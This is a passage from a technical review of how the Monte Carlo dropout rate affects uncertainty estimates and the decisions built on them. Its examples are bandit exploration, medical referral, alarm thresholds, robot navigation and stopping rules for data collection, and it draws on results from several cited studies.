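- In the casino task, there are 32 slot machines with binary identification numbers. Machines with an even number of ones pay 70% of the time and the others 30%. The agent sees a machine's number and either plays it or gets a machine at random.

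| Agent | Regret, mushrooms | Regret, casino |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete dropout | 252 | 1,258 |
| Dropout at a fixed rate | 658 | 1,536 |
| Random action 5% of the time | 1,718 | 2,718 |

Learning the dropout rate instead of fixing it cut regret by 62% on one task and 18% on the other. On the mushroom task, the agent also stopped exploring earlier, which fits the expectation that a fixed rate keeps an agent exploring for too long. But Collier and Urdiales Llorens do not state the fixed rate they used, and a different one might have made the difference in regret smaller.

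Their agent uses one mask to compare all actions in a context. This would prevent exploration in the linear bandit with equal weights, but here the action is an input to a nonlinear network. Different actions activate different units, so the same mask can raise the estimate for one action and lower it for another.

### How much tuning helps

*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) compared dropout with many other methods on contextual bandits built from real datasets. For each method, they ran a version with settings they thought reasonable, and usually two more with settings optimised by an automatic search on a single dataset. They call the dropout setting p the probability of dropping a unit, but values of 0.8 and 0.95 are more plausible as keep probabilities, which would mean dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.05. The networks trained on small batches of data at regular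 intervals.

| Dropout version | Probable rate | Training | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.2 | 20 batches every 20 steps | 30.5 |
| Tuned on the mushroom data | 0.2 | 50 batches every 50 steps | 20.3 |
| Tuned on the Statlog data | 0.05 | 100 batches every 5 steps | 26.4 |

A lower rank is better, and choosing actions at random had a mean rank of 51. Networks that always took the action with the highest predicted reward had mean ranks between 28.7 and 30.7, about the same as untuned dropout. Adding occasional random actions improved their mean ranks to between 23.2 and 24.4. Only one of the three dropout versions beat this method, which is much simpler.

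Tuning clearly helped, but the best version kept the original rate and changed only the training schedule. The version with a lower rate improved less, and its training also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rate. In early trials, p = 0.8 consistently beat p = 0.5. Riquelme and colleagues did not test a network with dropout only during training, so some of the benefit may have come from better predictions rather than exploration.

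They also designed a task, the wheel bandit, in which an agent that explores too little misses large rewards. Each context is a random point in a disc of radius 1. A safe action gives an average reward of 1.2 everywhere. The other four give 1.0, except that when the point is farther than δ from the center, one of them, determined by the quadrant, gives 50. If δ is 0.99, only about 2% of contexts offer the large reward. Untuned dropout did worse than networks that always took the action with the highest predicted reward. Dropout tuned on the mushroom data did better than those networks but was not competitive with the best methods. The most successful method was probably one that used a network to describe the context and exact Bayesian linear regression to predict the rewards, so a formula determined how its uncertainty shrank as it gathered data.

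A wrong posterior does not always make decisions worse. In a test with linear models, Riquelme and colleagues replaced the exact posterior with two approximations that ignore correlations between weights. The first gives each weight the variance it would have if the others were known, which is too narrow, yet it had slightly less regret than the exact posterior. The second gives each weight its correct individual variance but often draws implausible combinations of weights. With 30 weights per action, its regret was much higher because it explored too much in many directions at once. Dropout also ignores correlations, since it draws its mask entries independently. Correcting the size of the variance for each prediction might therefore not be enough to give good decisions.

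### Predictions that have to fit together

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses two coins to explain why separate variances are not enough. One coin is known to be fair, and the other always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. Both have a 50% chance of heads on a single flip, but the chance of two heads in two flips is 25% for the fair coin and 50% for the other. An agent that earns a reward for each head should try the second coin once and keep flipping it if it lands heads. To work this out, the agent needs a joint prediction, which gives the probabilities of several outcomes together.

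The benchmark generates classification problems from random neural networks, trains each method on the same data, and measures how far the method's predictions differ from the true probabilities. For dropout, the search covered ten rates from 0 to 0.9, three prior length-scales, two depths and two widths. The table gives the average loss for predicting one label and for predicting ten labels jointly.

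| Method | Loss, one label | Loss, ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Sampled posterior | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Tuned dropout improved the joint predictions of a single network by only 1.5%, compared with 26% for the ensemble with random prior functions. The comparison favours that ensemble, because its prior functions came from the same distribution as the functions it had to learn. But the search covered nearly the whole range of dropout rates, and the settings were scored partly on their joint predictions, so a badly chosen rate does not explain dropout's small improvement.

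The researchers then used these methods for Thompson sampling in a bandit with 1,000 actions, over 50,000 steps. They left out the sampled posterior because it would have needed far too much computation. Methods with better joint predictions had less regret, while the quality of single predictions did not correlate significantly with regret. The researchers kept the dropout rate fixed and reduced only the weight decay as the agent collected data. Reducing the weight decay slightly widens the spread in the one-layer network.

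*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) found the same relationship in reinforcement learning tasks, and gives an example of how large the loss can be. Suppose all but one of A actions give a reward half the time, and the remaining one gives a reward either always or never, with equal probability. Thompson sampling with the exact posterior soon tries the unknown action, and its regret stays bounded however many actions there are. An agent that uses only single predictions can't distinguish that action from the others, so its regret grows in proportion to A.

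## What a wrong rate does to alarms and referrals

An exploring agent's choices determine what data it sees next, but many other decisions are about one case at a time, such as whether a doctor should check a program's reading of a scan. People use the dropout variance for such decisions in several ways, which have different requirements.

| Decision | Example | What the estimate must get right |
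|---|---|---|
| Ranking cases | A doctor reads the most uncertain scans first | The order |
| Applying a fixed limit | A robot stops if the standard deviation exceeds 10 cm | The size |
| Adding epistemic variance to noise | An engineer leaves a margin for the total error | The size, in the same units as the noise |
| Collecting more data | A laboratory keeps measuring until the standard deviation is small enough | The size, and its fall as data arrive |

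### Ranking cases

If several one-layer networks of 500 units estimate different quantities, changing the dropout rate multiplies all their variances by the same number, so their order from least to most uncertain stays the same.

However, that order is the order of the squared predictions. Suppose one quantity averages 20 over 10,000 readings and another averages 2 over five readings, both with a noise standard deviation of 1. The posterior standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.45, but at a dropout rate of 0.2, the dropout standard deviations are 0.45 and 0.045. Someone who first checked the estimate with the larger dropout standard deviation would pick the well-measured one at any dropout rate.

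In deeper networks, retraining at a new dropout rate can change how cases rank by uncertainty. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues tested this on brain tumour outlines that their network drew at rates from 0.2 to 0.6. The region over which they averaged uncertainty affected the ranking more than the rate did. When they averaged inside the predicted tumour, patients with higher uncertainty had less accurate outlines, and this correlation stayed strong at every rate. The correlation weakened at high rates when they included a margin of five voxels (three-dimensional pixels) around the tumour. Uncertainty averaged over the whole brain had almost no relation to accuracy at any rate, probably because most of the brain is background that is easy to classify.

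### Referral tests

An uncertainty estimate of the wrong size can still be useful if only the order matters and the training data stay fixed. To measure how useful it is, a researcher can run a referral test, which means sorting test cases by uncertainty, referring the most uncertain share to a person, and measuring the error among the rest. Random referral leaves this error unchanged on average, so any reduction comes from the ranking. Multiplying every variance by the same positive number doesn't change the result because the order stays the same.

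Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, ran this test on two networks that sort brain MRI images into three tumour types and no tumour, with a dropout rate of 0.3 throughout. Accuracy was about 96% on all 1,112 test images and about 98% on those left after the most uncertain 5% were referred, so the roughly 56 referred images contained about half of all the errors. The networks' predicted probabilities were somewhat underconfident, but this did not affect referral because it used only their order.

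The score in that test was the entropy of the average class probabilities. Entropy can also be computed from a single pass with dropout off, so the result supports the referral rule but doesn't show how much the random masks contributed. A fair test of dropout would compare both scores on the same images.

In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models predicted whether students would answer questions correctly and referred the 20% of cases with the highest dropout variance to a teacher. Accuracy on the remaining cases rose by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points. The error rate was 1.45 to 1.60 times as high among the referred cases as among those kept, so the referred cases included 27% to 29% of the errors, compared with the 20% expected from random referral.

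Mosquera Rojas and colleagues measured the error among the cases not referred, at every possible share of referrals, and averaged the results. They did this only at a dropout rate of 0.25, which they had chosen for its balance of accuracy and calibration. The table compares ranking cases by predictive uncertainty with ranking them by its epistemic part alone, measured by mutual information.

| Prediction from the scan | Error without referral | Average error among cases kept, predictive | Average error among cases kept, epistemic |
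|---|---|---|---|
| IDH gene mutation | 18% | 10% | 10% |
| Loss of chromosome arms 1p and 19q | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| Tumour grade | 29% | 12% | 17% |

Disagreement between passes helped on all three tasks, but predictive uncertainty did as well or better. The margins of error are wide because the test set had at most 236 patients. Ensembles of five separately trained networks gave similar results.

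A referral rule can also lower accuracy among the predictions it keeps. *SECURE-AI* (2026) reports this for a network that detects coughs in sound recordings. The average entropy over 20 passes was 0.451 for wrong predictions and 0.571 for correct ones. On one dataset, keeping the half of the predictions with the lowest uncertainty reduced accuracy by 17.8 points. The paper attributes this to false positives that the network repeated with confidence from pass to pass, which kept their uncertainty low. Changing the dropout rate would not fix this if it only rescaled the uncertainty.

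### Fixed limits

A fixed limit is sensitive to the scale. Suppose a hospital processes 1,000 scans a day with a network trained at a dropout rate of 0.2, and sets a limit on the standard deviation that sends 50 of them to a doctor. Later, someone retrains the network at a rate of 0.5 and leaves the limit alone. By the one-layer formula, every standard deviation doubles. The effect on the number of alarms depends on how widely the standard deviations vary between scans. If their logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the numbers are:

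| Dropout rate | Standard deviations, relative to a rate of 0.2 | Scans over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Half | 1 |
| 0.2 | The same | 50 |
| 0.5 | Double | 400 |

At the higher rate, most of the extra alarms are false. If each scan takes five minutes to check, the daily checking time rises from about 4 hours to 33, and staff who see mostly false alarms may stop taking them seriously. At the lower rate, 49 of the 50 scans that used to reach a doctor no longer do. This error can do more harm and is harder to notice, because nobody has a reason to check a scan that raised no alarm.

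The best limit on the standard deviation depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with an unnecessary check. If a missed error does 100 times as much harm, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds 1%. So the hospital has to know which standard deviation corresponds to a 1% chance of error, and that value changes with the dropout rate.

Refitting the limit after each change of rate largely solves this problem, much as rescaling the variance does. Goncharov, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Autonomous Uncertainty Quantification for Computational Point-of-care Sensors*. Their network scores a paper-based blood test for Lyme disease between 0 and 1. They compared the score with dropout off to the average of 1,000 passes with random masks. If the two differed by more than about 0.12, a limit chosen on validation samples, the system marked the result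 "Do not use".

At a dropout rate of 10%, the rule removed four of the six missed infections from the blind test, along with five correct results. With those results removed, the share of infected samples that the test detected rose from 88.2% to 95.7%. Goncharov and colleagues then tried rates from 1% to 90%, refitting the limit each time. Performance changed little up to 50%. At 75%, the rule still removed four missed infections but also discarded 11 correct negative results, compared with four at a rate of 10%.

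This is good evidence that a wide range of rates can support the same decision if the limit is refitted. But the score was a shift in the average output, so the result may not carry over to limits on the variance. The best limit also hardly changed between dropout rates of 1% and 50%, which is surprising because dropping 1% of the units should barely shift the average output.

A limit chosen for one network may also fail to suit another with the same dropout rate. In *Confidence is Not Reliability*, Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026) compared two networks that outline brain tumours, using scans from 126 patients. They used a rate of 0.2 for both, without explaining why or testing others. In both networks, a wrongly labelled voxel had higher entropy than a correct one about 98% of the time, but most voxels are obvious background, which makes a high score easier to reach.

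With one of the networks, ranking whole patients by uncertainty also helped identify those with less accurate outlines. Wong and colleagues measured accuracy by the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, where 1 is perfect. The median overlap was 0.835 in the most uncertain quarter of patients and 0.925 in the least uncertain quarter.

The sizes of the estimates were much less consistent. The table shows the results for enhancing tumour, the part that takes up contrast dye and that doctors use to judge the response to treatment.

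| Network | Average overlap | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| SegResNet | 0.918 | 0.336 |
| UNet-Res | 0.714 | 0.054 |

The less accurate network had about a sixth of the entropy of the more accurate one. An entropy limit of 0.2 would flag most patients for the more accurate network and very few for the other. UNet-Res gave almost no warning, even for patients whose overlap was below 0.6. The shared dropout rate can't be the only cause of the difference in entropy, because entropy includes an aleatoric part and SegResNet had no dropout during training.

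Wong and colleagues also report a calibration error of 0.915 for UNet-Res on enhancing tumour, which is hard to reconcile with the reported overlap of 0.714. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, such a large error would require at least 83% of the voxels they counted to be wrong, which would limit the overlap to about 0.29. The calibration figure is probably a mistake, so the low entropy is better evidence of overconfidence.

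Small networks can have the opposite problem. Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, used MC dropout in a network that identifies cell types from gene activity, with two layers of 10 units and a dropout rate of 0.3. Its predictions were uncertain for every cell. The small number of units may be the reason. By the one-layer formula, the standard deviation at that rate is 21% of the mean output with 10 units but only 3% with 500. An uncertainty limit set on a wider network could therefore flag every cell.

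The size of the uncertainty can also decide whether a design meets an engineering limit. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* used learned dropout rates, and its bands of two standard deviations on either side of the prediction had average widths of 12.6 to 15.3 mm. Suppose a bumper may move at most 190 mm and the network predicts 184 mm. With a band 14 mm wide, the upper end is 191 mm and the design fails. If the standard deviation were half as large, the upper end would be 187.5 mm and the design would pass.

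### Adding epistemic variance to noise

When a decision uses the total variance, a wrong dropout rate can even change how cases rank. Suppose case A has a noise variance of 4 and an epistemic variance of 1, while case B has a noise variance of 1 and an epistemic variance of 3. The totals are 5 and 4, so A is less certain. If the wrong rate makes both epistemic variances four times too large, the totals become 8 and 13, and B appears less certain. Ranking the cases by epistemic variance alone would give the same order at either rate.

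The two variances must also be in the same units, so anyone who rescaled the targets for training has to convert the reported variance back first.

A robot that keeps its distance from obstacles needs to know the likely size of the total error in its distance estimates. Suppose it leaves a margin of two reported standard deviations and the errors are Gaussian. If the reported standard deviation is correct, an obstacle is closer than estimated by more than the margin 2.3% of the time. If the true standard deviation is twice the reported one, this happens 16% of the time. If it is half, this almost never happens, but the robot may avoid doorways that are wide enough.

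Laser scanners on indoor robots miss glass walls and table tops. In *Deep Network Uncertainty Maps for Indoor Navigation*, Verdoja, Lundell and Kyrki (2018) trained a network with dropout to estimate the true distance to the nearest obstacle from the laser readings. They used a dropout rate of 50% after each convolutional layer and did not vary it. Verdoja and Kyrki later cited this work as an example of setting such values in advance or by trial.

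They built maps from the estimated distances and uncertainties, then had a simulated robot plan 400 paths with each map. For comparison, they trained a separate network to predict the size of the distance errors, assuming either a Gaussian distribution or a Laplace distribution, which allows more large errors.

| Map | Paths with a collision | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Laser map only | 23 | 5.75% |
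| With MC dropout | 76 | 19.00% |
| With predicted Gaussian errors | 71 | 17.75% |
| With predicted Laplace errors | 0 | 0% |

Adding the dropout map more than tripled the number of collisions. The reported uncertainty rose strongly with the estimated distance, although Verdoja and colleagues saw no reason for this in the sensor. Estimates made close to a table or window therefore looked almost certain, and the map failed to mark the whole obstacle. Lowering the dropout rate would make nearby estimates look even more certain. Raising it would also increase the uncertainty for distant obstacles, and the MC dropout map was already too uncertain about clearly free space.

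The dropout rate was probably not the main cause of the collisions, because the Gaussian network, which didn't use dropout to estimate uncertainty, had almost as many. Verdoja and colleagues blame the Gaussian assumption. The comparison also disadvantages dropout, because dropout's map used only the spread across passes, while the other two used predictions of the whole error.

### Changing the weight on uncertainty

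Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, varied the weight that a robot gives to its uncertainty. Their drones and model car learn to avoid obstacles from camera images, and slow down when a collision seems likely. The estimated probability of a collision uses the same sigmoid function as Concrete dropout:

sigmoid(mean + λ × standard deviation)

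The mean and standard deviation come from several networks, each trained on its own resample of the data and run with dropout. Kahn and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.2 with 50 networks in simulation, and 0.05 with five networks on the real vehicles. They gave no reason for either rate and did not test others.

λ and the standard deviation enter the formula only as a product, so doubling λ has the same effect as doubling every standard deviation. If the mean is −2 and λ is 1, the collision probability is 27% with a standard deviation of 1 and 50% with a standard deviation of 2. The experiments with λ therefore indicate the effect of wrongly scaled standard deviations, although a new dropout rate could also change the mean predictions.

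In simulation, the drone crashed at high speed during training when it ignored uncertainty (λ = 0). Positive values of λ made crashes slower, but overly large values kept the drone from reaching its target speed. The real drone also crashed much less with λ = 2 than with λ = 0, but its final performance was worse. On the car, λ = 1 reduced crashes above 0.6 metres per second by 13%, though this result comes from only two repeats of the experiment.

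When Kahn and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with a constant, small constants did not improve safety, and a large one made the drone safer but greatly reduced its performance. The benefit therefore came at least partly from how the standard deviation varied between situations, and not from general caution alone. The resampled networks also contributed to that variation, so the experiment does not show how much of it came from dropout.

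Kahn and colleagues write that uncertainty estimates that are too optimistic can lead to catastrophic crashes, and that if the estimates are too pessimistic, "the robot will be perpetually scared". They suggest that excessive pessimism may partly explain the real drone's weaker final performance. The drone may also have settled into a poor strategy, since the method does not actively look for better ones.

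### Deciding whether to collect more data

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, note that scientists take high uncertainty as a sign that they may need more data. This requires an estimate that falls as the data accumulate. For an event with an unknown probability, a flat prior and N observations give a posterior variance of

m(1 − m)/(N + 3)

where m is the posterior mean. If m is 0.5 and a laboratory wants a standard deviation of 0.05, it can stop after 97 observations.

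A one-layer dropout network with 100 units gives no such stopping point. Once its average output has settled near 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.025 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.060 at a rate of 0.6. The laboratory would stop at its first check with the lower rate, even after 10 observations, and would never stop with the higher one. Even if a rate gave the right standard deviation at 97 observations, the laboratory couldn't use it to decide when to stop, because the network would have reported the same value earlier.

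The laboratory may also want to use uncertainty estimates to decide where to measure next. Grefsrud and colleagues tested six methods, including MC dropout, on artificial classification problems. All were reasonably well calibrated, but none of the neural network methods consistently gave higher uncertainty for inputs far from the training data. A laboratory relying on these estimates could miss the regions it knew least about.
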